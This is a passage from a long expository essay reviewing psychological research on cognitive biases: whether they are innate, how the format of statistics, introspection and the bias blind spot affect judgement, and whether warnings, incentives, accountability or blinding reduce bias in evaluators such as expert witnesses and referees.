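This plausibly explains why nobody is free of bias. It explains any particular bias less well, because Korteling and colleagues sort known biases under these headings without predicting how strong each will be. They list base-rate neglect among 15 biases that come from association, yet people do far better when the same facts are presented in a different format, although the brain's wiring is the same. A bias that comes from that wiring also isn't necessarily innate, since everything people learn is stored there too.

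Martie Haselton, an evolutionary psychologist, and David Buss proposed a different explanation in 2000, called error management theory. Suppose that a rustle in the grass is a snake one time in twenty, and that a bite is 100 times as bad as the effort of jumping away. Over twenty rustles, never jumping is five times as bad as always jumping, even though always jumping is a mistake 19 times out of 20. Natural selection should therefore favour a bias towards whichever error is less harmful. The theory has some support from hearing, where listeners tend to judge an approaching sound to be closer than it is, which gives them extra time to get out of the way.

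Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson pointed out in 2010 that these consequences justify jumping, but not believing that the snake is there. A person could correctly estimate the chance of a snake at 5 per cent and jump anyway. The theory therefore explains cautious behaviour better than it explains false beliefs. Evaluators can likewise act cautiously without changing their estimates. A physician may order a second test on a slight suspicion, but should still tell the patient that cancer is unlikely.

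Evidence from other species gives some support to the idea that biases are innate. The psychologist Tom Stafford writes in *Bias mitigation* (2015) that animals sometimes make the same mistakes as people, which suggests that these errors do not require human pride or ideology. Evidence from different cultures is harder to interpret. Anchoring varied in strength across ten countries. Kahneman and Tversky compared biases to visual illusions, as Gigerenzer (1991) noted, and Heuer compared them to the Müller-Lyer illusion. But in the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues reported that this illusion was strong in Illinois and almost absent among San foragers in southern Africa. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone disputed the cultural explanation in 2025, partly because the illusion also appears in animals and in children who have just gained sight after being born blind. Psychologists therefore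 still disagree about the origin of even the standard example of a built-in error.

Differences within one country are also large. In Weber and colleagues' study, students preparing to teach at the most academic type of school solved 50 per cent of the problems, and the other students solved 21 per cent. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Fenwick and colleagues add that training and diagrams improve answers even when the figures are given as percentages, and that a few people solve such problems without any help.

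This evidence rules out the idea that everyone is born with the same fixed errors, though it doesn't prove that biases have no innate basis. People probably do inherit limits. They have little time and attention, they form associations automatically, and they cannot forget on request. Everyone therefore needs shortcuts, and every shortcut will fail in some situations. Which ones fail, and how badly, depends largely on what people have learned and how the problem is presented. If "hard-wired" only means automatic, it also describes the Regensburg students who turned easy counts back into difficult percentages.

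### Changing the information

If people judge better when information comes in a form that suits the mind, an institution can improve their judgements by changing the form. One of Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's team visited 20 German public health centres as a client at low risk of HIV. Fifteen of the 20 counsellors told him that if he tested positive, it would be 99.9 or 100 per cent certain that he was infected. Of 10,000 such men, about one had the virus and would test positive, and about one of the others would test positive by mistake. A man who tested positive therefore had about a 50 per cent chance of being infected, and a counsellor who had learned to explain the risk by counting people in this way could hardly have got it wrong.

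Hoffrage and Gigerenzer also warn against percentages that leave out the starting point. Health authorities have told women that screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by 25 per cent. In the figures Hoffrage and Gigerenzer cite, this is a fall from 4 deaths to 3 per 1,000 women within ten years. An official comparing two screening programmes needs such counts to see how many lives each could save.

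People can also learn to convert percentages into natural frequencies themselves. Peter Sedlmeier designed a computer course that taught students to do this, and compared it with a course on Bayes' rule. Five weeks later, the typical student from his course solved 90 per cent of the problems, compared with 15 per cent for the typical student taught Bayes' rule.

This advice has much in common with the case for procedure, since both aim to change the conditions of a judgement rather than the mind of the person making it. Stafford told a group of employment judges that biases come from shortcuts nobody can do without, and concluded that people should rely on groups, rules and institutions to counteract the biases. In an adversarial trial, for example, each advocate looks for evidence for one side, so confirmation bias works equally in both directions. Gigerenzer is warier of institutions that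 steer people. Unlike Ahlstrom-Vij, he objects to policies that treat citizens as incurably irrational, and would rather give them information they can understand.

Better formats for statistics have narrower uses than blinding or fixed criteria. Somebody has to know the numbers and choose the group in which to count. A hiring panel has no reliable count of how many applicants with a given CV turn out well. The choice of group matters when, for example, a DNA profile from a crime scene would match one unrelated person in a million. In a city of five million, about five innocent people would match, which makes the evidence look weak on its own. If only 200 people could have entered the building, the expected number of innocent matches is 0.0002, and the same evidence looks overwhelming. The defence will prefer the first count and the prosecution the second, so a laboratory that reports in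 natural frequencies needs a rule for choosing the group before it knows which side has asked.

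## Whether people notice their own biases

A rule like this would be unnecessary if examiners could notice their own bias toward the side that hired them and correct for it. The case for procedure assumes that they usually can't, because biases aren't visible to introspection, the examination of one's own thoughts, feelings and motives. Psychologists' confidence in this assumption is based in large part on one 1977 article, and recent experiments suggest that the assumption is only partly true.

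### Explanations that sound right

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. Fifty-two passers-by examined a row of four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and when asked directly whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. The experimenters had been testing whether smell affected the choice and discovered the effect of position by accident.

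In their experiment, students watched one of two versions of a filmed interview with a lecturer who had a foreign accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other, but his looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found all three attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that liking or disliking the man had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version even claimed the reverse, that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

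In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the words when asked to explain their answers. They said, for example, that their mothers used Tide.

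People also reported influences that did not exist. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. The noise had made no detectable difference to the ratings. An interviewer who raises a score to make up for a noisy room may therefore be distorting a score that was right.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their judgements much as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause. If so, they should be right when the real cause is plausible and wrong when it isn't. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car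 accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how the details had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such details would have.

| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
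| Sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −.31 | .89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate. On the other three qualities, the readers were mostly wrong, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. Having made the judgements themselves seemed to give the readers no advantage in identifying what had influenced them.

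The figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each correlation comes from only five points, one for each detail. By the usual formula, a correlation of .14 from five points is compatible with a true value between about −.85 and .91. The points are also averages over many readers, so they could hide individuals who knew what had swayed them. Critics who reanalysed the data soon afterwards found evidence that the readers had some insight. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

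### What the shoppers were unaware of

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) sets out four requirements for a fair test of awareness. Its results should not depend on things that don't affect the behaviour itself, such as a wish to look sensible (reliability). The test should cover the information people actually used (relevance). It should be given while they are deciding or as soon as possible afterwards (immediacy), under conditions that help them remember that information (sensitivity).

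Newell and Shanks argue that the question about the stockings fails the test of relevance. Suppose a shopper examines the four pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair if it is no worse than the one before. If none is worse, she ends up with the pair on the right. She has judged each pair on quality, so she is correct to say that quality decided her choice. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), makes the related argument that researchers have blamed introspection for missing the causes of a mental process when its proper object is the process itself.

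This is a better defence of the shopper's honesty than of her judgement. A referee who follows the same rule when reading four equally good proposals will favour whichever comes last, and she can describe her reasoning accurately without knowing that their order decided the result. If people can report the rule they followed, a colleague who asks her how she compared the proposals may discover the problem, whereas one who asks whether the order influenced her will probably hear that it did not.

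Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people explained their own behaviour more accurately than observers could. They conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. This is a judgement about the quality of the tests, and flaws in a test of awareness do not show that people were aware.

### Less biased than everyone else

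Psychologists have also asked people how biased they think they are, and Ahlstrom-Vij's argument against relying on self-correction depends on the answer.

The term "bias blind spot" comes from *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002). In the first survey, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and that of the average American at 6.75. Students at a selective university might in fact be less biased than the average American, so the next survey asked 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. They rated themselves at 5.05 on average and the average classmate at 5.85. The students in a class cannot, on average, be less biased than the average student in it, so some of them must have misjudged themselves,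 their classmates or both. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport gave similar results.

The students did, however, rate themselves about as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues argued that people can see these failings in themselves, at least once a deadline has passed, but seldom see their biases this way.

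Emily Pronin developed a theory of why people overlook their own biases. People who wonder if they are biased look inward for a biased motive, find none and conclude that they are fair, but they judge other people by their actions. Pronin calls this excessive trust in one's own introspection the introspection illusion (*The Introspection Illusion*, 2009). If a bias works outside awareness, biased and unbiased people alike should expect to find no trace of it, so the search can't show whether someone is biased, even though finding nothing feels like evidence of fairness. A physician who accepts gifts from a drug company can honestly report that she never meant to favour its products, even if she does favour them.

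Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two other sources of the blind spot: people like to think well of themselves, and they assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. She also reports that teaching people about the limits of introspection removed the blind spot. It was not yet known whether those people then judged more fairly, and people can admit that they are as biased as everyone else without becoming less biased.

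### How much of the blind spot is real

The original surveys were small, so Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated them with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States (*Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, 2021). Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, and the effect was large (d = 1.00, 95% CI 0.67 to 1.33). They also claimed to have fewer visible shortcomings, such as procrastination (d = 0.34). Trust in introspection doesn't easily explain this second result, since people who procrastinate usually know it. Self-flattery probably contributes to both results, but the gap was clearly larger for biases, as Pronin's theory predicts.

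Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested 1,057 people on 18 biases and found a blind spot for each bias. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating in the larger of their two experiments was 4.20 for oneself and 4.73 for the average respondent. But they suspect that much of this gap comes from how the questions are asked. In a typical questionnaire, people read that psychologists have found some bias, and are then asked whether the average person has it. Sensible readers will say yes because of what they have just read, but they are free to answer differently about themselves because they have read nothing about their own case.

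Mandel and colleagues derived two predictions from this idea, and both came true. More people rated others above the midpoint of the scale than rated themselves above it (74 against 50 per cent in the larger experiment). Self-ratings also varied more from person to person than ratings of others. They add that in the 2002 survey, students rated a parent about as biased as themselves, which makes sense if we can infer little about a particular person from a general statement about people.

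This evidence is suggestive, but it does little to distinguish their explanation from its rivals. If people flatter themselves, fewer of them will give themselves a high rating, whatever they read in the questionnaire. Self-ratings should also vary more because each person is rating somebody different, while everyone's "average respondent" is the same. The wording of the questions gives some reason to doubt the explanation too. Seven of the 14 descriptions in the larger experiment attribute the tendency only to "some people", which ought to weaken the hint. Yet the average gap for those seven (d = 0.32) was almost the same as for six others without that limit (0.33). A better test would give some participants a description with no claim about how common the bias is.

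This study gave little support to Pronin's theory either. The theory predicts that people rely mainly on introspection when they assess themselves, but participants reported relying more on how people generally behave, whether they were assessing themselves or others. How much they favoured introspection for themselves explained only about 1 per cent of the differences in the size of the blind spot. These reports are limited as evidence because they depend on people knowing how they reached a judgement, which is the ability in dispute.

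The blind spot had little to do with actual bias. Mandel and colleagues also gave 404 people tasks that measured six of the biases. People who claimed to be unusually unbiased did slightly better than the rest on the halo effect, but did not differ reliably on the other five. People with higher scores on a reasoning test tended to have larger blind spots, and lower actual bias did not explain this. A single task measures a person's bias poorly, so a weak link could have gone undetected, but a laboratory choosing evaluators would still learn very little by asking applicants how objective they are.

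A large blind spot may do harm even if it doesn't indicate more bias. According to Yang, Hitti and colleagues (2025), in *Judgement and Decision Making*, people with larger blind spots are more likely to ignore advice and benefit less from training against other biases. Mandel and colleagues cite surveys in which forensic experts saw bias as much more of a problem for their peers than for themselves. Experts who think this way may well resist safeguards on their own work, even if they consider them useful for others.

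### Asking straight after the judgement

Questionnaires about the blind spot ask people about their general tendencies. A referee might deny that she is prone to anchoring but still realise, just after scoring a proposal, that a colleague's score had raised hers. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, looked for this kind of awareness. In two studies, 727 people did tasks that were each designed to produce one of 11 well-known biases, including anchoring and the halo effect. They then reported whether and how they thought each bias had influenced them.

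Across the tasks, the correlation between reported and actual influence was between 0.3 and 0.45. This is strong evidence that people are not completely blind to their biases. Morris and colleagues add that many participants were almost perfectly aware, but each did at most 11 tasks, so a few could appear that aware by chance.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. Here that is 9 to 20 per cent, so at least 80 per cent of the variation in actual influence was unrelated to what people reported. If both quantities follow bell curves, someone who reports more influence than the typical participant was in fact influenced more about 60 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

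Suppose that the interviewers at Ms Green's law firm mark black applicants down by an average of 6 points, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the firm knew the average and added 6 points to every black applicant's score, the scores would typically still be off by 4. The firm could then ask the interviewers how strongly race had swayed them and use their answers to adjust each score as well as possible. If those answers had a correlation of 0.3 with the actual bias, the typical error would fall to 3.8 points, and with a correlation of 0.45 it would fall to 3.6. The gain is small, even though this firm has information that no real firm has. Even this gain assumes that interviewers would report racial bias as frankly as volunteers report anchoring.

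A correlation also doesn't show whether people judge the size of a bias correctly. If three interviewers were off by 6, 7 and 8 points and thought they were off by 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be perfect, but all three would correct by far too little. Knowing the size of a bias is one of Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting it successfully, and these results don't show that people meet that condition.

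The true correlation may also be higher, because one task measures only roughly how far a bias moved a particular person, and measurement error weakens correlations. If half of the variation in the measured influence were error, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.42. People may therefore know more about their biases than these figures suggest, but estimating how much more would require better measures.

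### Knowing one's reasons

People know much more about the reasons they use openly. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table listed nine features of each option, such as a home's size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers worked out the actual weights by finding those that best fitted each person's choices.

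For homes, the average correlation between a participant's reported and actual weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For films it was 0.57. The researchers had also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average of 0.44. Only three of them predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure.

Observers did worse than participants in this experiment, unlike in Nisbett and Bellows's. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and could earn a bonus for working out the weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. So participants apparently knew something about their choices that observers could not infer. Morris and colleagues think this was probably direct introspection, but accept that participants might have used other private knowledge, such as memories of homes they had chosen before.

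About half of the participants in the homes studies based every choice on a single feature, which is easy to report. Excluding these participants, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. A more serious limitation for evaluators is that all nine features were on display and were legitimate reasons for choosing. Participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. The experiments therefore resemble a hiring panel member recalling how much weight she gave to experience and references. They don't show that she would know whether an applicant's accent had affected her reading of those references. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be harder to detect when nobody lists them, and that people may prefer not to know about their social biases or admit them.

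Heuer thought biases were like optical illusions. If so, people might do worst at detecting errors in vision. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026) tested this in *Introspecting visual biases* with three such errors. People briefly saw 11 to 100 dots and guessed the number, usually too low. They adjusted one circle to match the size of another, whose apparent size depended on the circles around it. They also marked where a moving fish had vanished, typically too far along its path. After some or all of these answers, the experimenters asked in which direction the answer was wrong.

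People correctly said that they had guessed too few dots, but this could reflect a general belief that one undercounts crowds rather than insight into the particular guess. The results for the circles and the fish are harder to explain this way, because people's replies tracked their errors from one trial to the next. They had some sense of which way they had gone wrong.

In their 1977 article, Nisbett and Wilson reasoned that if people knew about influences such as the halo effect, they would correct for them and the effects would disappear. The existence of a bias would then be evidence that people are unaware of it. But the people who guessed too few dots could say that their guesses were low, and they had still not raised them. Perhaps they knew the direction of the error but not its size, or perhaps they thought about it only because somebody asked.

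### Noticing without being asked

In all of these recent experiments, participants were asked about a specific influence. An experimenter who asks whether a number swayed an estimate has already identified the number as a possible influence, so the participant has only that one to consider. A referee has to think of it herself, among dozens of other possible influences, while concentrating on the manuscript. This is harder, much as recalling a name unaided is harder than recognising it on a list.

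The best illustration is still the word-pair experiment, in which almost no students mentioned the pairs when they explained their answers freely. When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, about a third agreed that the words had probably had an effect, though some of them may have agreed only because the question suggested it. For one of the eight words, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number the pairs could have affected, and for another, nobody reported any influence.

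An institution could ask interviewers on its scoring form, immediately after each interview, whether the applicant's accent, looks or place in the queue had affected the score. Given the weak correlations, it would make more sense to treat a "yes" as grounds for a second, independent assessment than to let the interviewer adjust her own score. A "no" should count for less than a "yes", particularly from people with a reason to give it. An expert witness who says under oath that her fee has not influenced her may be sincere but mistaken, as most of the shoppers who denied that position had mattered probably were.

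## Whether warnings, effort and rewards remove a bias

An expert witness who suspects that her fee is influencing her can try to ignore it, and most of her colleagues would expect this to help. In 2017, Jeff Kukucka, Saul Kassin, Patricia Zapf and Itiel Dror published a survey of 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries. Most thought they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing. A year later, the same team reported on 1,099 mental health professionals who do evaluations for courts. Most were concerned about bias, but most also believed that willpower could reduce it.

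In *Forensic Psychologists' Perceptions of Bias and Potential Correction Strategies*, Neal and Brodsky (2016) interviewed 20 board-certified forensic psychologists in the United States about how they deal with bias. All 20 recommended introspection, and none mentioned blinding. Several took on difficult cases because they trusted themselves more than their colleagues to stay objective. Neal and Brodsky then listed 25 strategies from the interviews, and 351 forensic psychologists rated each from −2 (very useless) to +2 (very useful).

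| Strategy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Examining one's conclusions critically, for example by considering other hypotheses | 1.84 |
| Continuous introspection about personal biases | 1.57 |
| Intentionally controlling existing bias | 1.28 |
| Checking one's past decisions, for example how often they suited the side that hired | 1.22 |
| Using structured evaluation methods | 1.20 |
| Accepting only cases in which bias is unlikely | 0.40 |

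Twenty-two of the 25 strategies averaged above 1, so the psychologists may have approved of anything that sounded conscientious. The survey also can't show how many would support blinding, which was not on the list because no interviewee had suggested it. But it is striking that introspection scored higher than structured methods and turning down risky cases scored so low. Board-certified psychologists were no better than the rest at telling effective strategies from ineffective ones.

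Dror calls this trust in willpower the illusion of control. However, the surveys mostly found a belief that effort *reduces* bias. This is weaker than the claim that effort removes it, and both claims can be tested.

### Warnings about anchors

Forewarning means telling people about a bias before they judge and asking them to avoid it. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested several forms on 408 students who knew little about how many physicians their town had. Most of the students copied down a large ID number, said whether the local phone book listed more or fewer physicians than that number, and then estimated how many it listed. A control group saw no number.

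Some students read a warning that a number in one's head can influence later answers. It included an example and a request not to let this happen. The warnings differed in detail and timing. Some correctly said that large numbers push estimates up, and one wrongly said that they push estimates down.

| What the students saw | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No anchor | 219 |
| Anchor, before any warning | 745 |
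| General warning that large numbers raise estimates, then anchor | 487 |
| The same warning with specific mention of the ID number, then anchor | 539 |
| Anchor, then the specific warning before the comparison | 501 |
| False warning that large numbers lower estimates, then anchor | 641 |

Every group that saw the anchor gave significantly higher estimates than the control group, whatever warning it received, and Wilson and colleagues concluded that forewarning had failed. The warnings did not remove the bias, but they may have reduced it. The 745 in the table comes from students who gave an estimate, then read a warning and had a chance to revise. Compared with that figure, the three accurate warnings cut the anchor's effect by about 40 to 50 per cent. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because a few very high guesses can distort such averages and the differences among the anchored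 groups were mostly too small to rule out chance. The students who revised their estimates did lower them significantly, but not by enough to remove the bias.

Students who learned about anchoring late in the experiment rated other people as more susceptible to it, but no warning changed how much influence students said the anchor had on their own answers. This is another example of the bias blind spot, which may explain why they corrected too little.

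Judges also use warnings when they tell jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence they have heard. In 2006, Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 studies of this practice, with 8,474 participants. The evidence still tended to influence verdicts after the instruction, though jurors seemed more likely to comply if the judge explained why it was inadmissible.

### Paying for accuracy

A warning may fail because people don't try hard enough. In another experiment, Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two to the student who most closely estimated the number of physicians. The anchor raised estimates about as much with this prize as without it. Students competing for the prize thought the anchor influenced them less than it influenced other people, so the extra effort may have affected their confidence more than their answers. But only 58 students took part, and a small chance of a free dinner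 is a weak incentive.

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested much larger rewards on 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two about a different bias for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 if a randomly chosen answer was right. The larger sum was more than the typical student's monthly income.

The tasks included the breast-screening problem and a similar one about car accidents, with the figures given in percentages and in counts. There were also puzzles such as the bat and the ball. In a card task, students chose which of four cards to turn over to find out whether a rule was false. One version used numbers and colours, and the other was about under-age drinking in a bar. In the anchoring task, students compared quantities with an arbitrary number based on their phone number and year of birth.

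| Task | Correct answers, all payment levels together | Significantly better for $130 than for $1.30? |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 39% | Yes |
| Base rates, in percentages | 11% | No |
| Base rates, in counts with a diagram | 26% | No |
| Card task, numbers and colours | 14% | No |
| Card task, drinkers in a bar | 57% | No |
| Estimates after an anchor | Answers correlated .38 to .60 with the anchor | No |

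The students tried harder for the large bonus, spending about 40 per cent longer on each question. But their scores improved significantly only on the puzzles, by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. Even at the highest pay, between 40 and 90 per cent of answers were wrong, depending on the task. The samples were large enough to rule out all but modest gains, with upper limits between 3 and 18 percentage points. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected performance to improve by 25 per cent at each step up in pay.

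Rewording the card task helped far more than offering students a month's income. The two versions have the same logical structure, but four times as many students solved the one about drinkers. Enke and colleagues think that many students lacked a way to solve the harder problems, so extra time did not help. Anyone who adds up the two prices in the bat-and-ball problem can see that the tempting answer is wrong, but a student who has never learned how to combine a base rate with a test result has no such check.

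The anchoring result is harder to interpret because students earned the bonus only if their estimate was within 2 of the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. A student who moved from 30 points too high to 15 points too high would be much less biased but still earn nothing. The rule rewarded students for knowing the answer, and those who didn't know how long light takes to reach Jupiter couldn't find out by concentrating. Wilson and colleagues found that an arbitrary number had less influence on people who knew a lot about the subject, probably because they could recall an answer.

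### Having to justify a judgement

Institutions also try to make evaluators careful by holding them accountable, for example by requiring written reasons. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in 1983 with evidence from a murder case. Participants who did not expect to justify their verdict were more inclined to think the defendant guilty when they read the incriminating evidence first. The order had no such effect on participants who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict. It still affected those who learned this only after reading the evidence, presumably because they had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier evidence.

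Accountability can also make judgements worse. In 1989, Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from useful facts mixed with irrelevant ones. People who expected to have to justify their predictions let the irrelevant facts influence them more. They were probably trying to take account of all the information, which makes sense only when all of it is relevant.

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thought only under narrow conditions. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will be asked to justify it. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Its views should also be unknown, because people tend to shift towards views they know the audience holds.

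An expert witness meets few of these conditions. She usually knows which conclusion would please the attorney who hired her. She also knows that the other side will cross-examine her, but this may lead her to prepare to defend her opinion instead of testing it. One of the psychologists whom Neal and Brodsky interviewed used likely cross-examination questions to look for missing data and counterarguments. They think this can help early in an evaluation but may make an expert more biased if she does it to strengthen an existing opinion. A hiring panel can meet the conditions more easily by telling its members, before they open the files, that they will have to explain their scores to someone who has not expressed a preference.

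Disclosing a conflict of interest, a related safeguard, can also backfire. In a study published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the other person knew about their incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. The advisers had a reason to mislead, so this was not purely a cognitive bias, but a court that hears about an expert's fee must also decide how much to discount the expert's evidence.

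### Correcting too much

People can also overcorrect. To explain this, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty proposed in the 1990s, in their flexible correction model, that people who want to be accurate adjust their judgement according to their own theory of how something has influenced them. If they think it made them too generous, they become harsher by the amount they think it affected them. Someone with the wrong theory can therefore correct in the wrong direction, or introduce a bias where there was none.

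The false warning about anchors fits this model. Students who read that large numbers lower estimates gave higher answers than students who read the truth. Petty, Wegener and Paul White reported a clearer example in 1998. People who thought carefully about a message were persuaded equally by likeable and dislikeable speakers. Similar people who were asked not to let their feelings about the speaker affect them found the dislikeable speaker more persuasive.

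The best-known evidence for overcorrection comes from priming, in which exposure to a word or idea influences a later judgement. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993), German students listened to tones and wrote down the words that came before them. For some students, four of the words meant roughly "friendly" or "helpful", and for others they meant "dishonourable". Half of the students then answered questions that reminded them of the word task. All of them heard about Thomas, who has access to the faculty's offices and gives a desperate friend some of the questions for an exam, and rated how much they liked him on a nine-point scale, shown here so that higher numbers mean more liking.

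| | After friendly words | After dishonourable words |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 |

Without a reminder, the friendly words raised the rating by 1.15 points compared with the dishonourable ones. With a reminder, they lowered it by 1.35 points. If the students were correcting for the words, they corrected by slightly more than twice the original bias and ended up no more accurate than before. But when the same students described Thomas in their own words, the reminder almost removed the difference. Two independent judges scored these descriptions on a five-point scale, and the averages after a reminder were 2.55 and 2.57.

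This is weak evidence, since each group had only about 20 people and Strack and colleagues had not predicted the reversal. Later work has also cast doubt on priming. In a classic experiment, people who had unscrambled hostile sentences then judged a man called Donald to be more hostile, by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Randy McCarthy and colleagues published a replication in 2018, and its main analysis, which covered 22 laboratories and 5,610 participants, found an effect of 0.08 points. The task was different from Strack's, but the result suggests that the bias his students supposedly overcorrected for may usually be tiny.

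Wegener and Petty's model concerns what people believe has influenced them, so it does not depend on priming being real. If the priming words had almost no effect on anyone, people who corrected for them would introduce an error.

### Whether suppression strengthens a bias

Dror presents no data of his own for the claim that trying to suppress a bias can increase it. The idea comes from Daniel Wegner, who in the 1980s asked people not to think of a white bear. They thought of it anyway, and when he later let them think of it, they did so more often than people who had been allowed to think of it from the start. Wegner argued that a person avoiding a thought has to keep checking for it, which keeps it in mind.

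Neil Macrae and colleagues applied this to stereotypes in 1994. They showed people a photograph of a skinhead and asked them to describe a typical day in his life, telling some of them to avoid stereotypes. Those people wrote less stereotyped descriptions. But when everyone then described a second skinhead without that instruction, the people who had suppressed the stereotype used it more than the others. An interviewer who works hard to be fair to one applicant might likewise be less fair to the next if she relaxes.

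A 2020 meta-analysis by Deming Wang and colleagues found that unwanted thoughts tend to return more strongly after people stop suppressing them. During suppression, the thoughts become more frequent only if another task takes up people's attention. This supports Wegner's theory about thoughts, but people can have a thought without letting it change a score. In the experiments on anchoring, people who tried harder were no more biased. The accurate warnings seem to have lowered estimates towards the control group's, and a bonus of a month's income did not make performance significantly worse on any task. Dror is therefore right that suppression *can* backfire, but the claim is too strong as a general description of what happens when evaluators try to be fair, because the risk is mainly with stereotypes, after the effort ends or when the evaluator is busy.

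### Knowing which way to correct

Effort helps most when people can check their answer or know which way it is wrong. Many Americans who are asked when George Washington became president start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move forward because they know he was elected later. In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that warnings and payments led people to move further from starting points they had chosen themselves, such as 1776, but not from numbers that an experimenter had supplied.

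Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) offered a simpler explanation. People given a number by someone else often don't know whether the truth is above or below it. After a first adjustment, they may think they have gone too far, so further thought can bring their estimates back towards the anchor. When people were sure of the direction, paying them for accuracy moved their estimates further from the anchor, whether they or the experimenter had chosen it. The mechanism is still disputed, because *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from anchors in only one direction.

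This helps to explain why Wilson's accurate warnings may have worked in part. The students learned which way the number would push them but not how far. Fischhoff's volunteers also had a hint about the size of their bias and still did no better, so information about a bias is not always enough to remove it.

Nobody has run an equally direct test for several of the biases that matter most to evaluators. The forensic experts gave higher risk scores when they thought they were working for the prosecution, even though they had a professional duty to be impartial. The experimenters did not warn them about allegiance or pay them for accuracy. Good intentions did not prevent the bias, though a specific warning might have reduced it. To correct her scores, a warned expert would still have to estimate how many points her allegiance had shifted each one.

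A grant referee may have seen a colleague's score of 50 before giving her own. Promising her a bonus or asking for written reasons may make her read the proposal more carefully, which is useful. But if she doesn't know whether the proposal deserves more or less than 50, she can't tell which way the score has pulled her. She wouldn't have to work this out if the agency had kept the score from her until she had given her own.

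## Whether hiding or delaying information helps evaluators

The main attraction of blinding is that a colleague's score cannot sway a referee who has never seen it. The evaluator does not have to meet any of Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting a judgement, so blinding works equally well whether or not evaluators think they are biased. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, Emily Pronin, the psychologist known for her work on the introspection illusion, considers limiting exposure to biasing information the most effective defence against bias.

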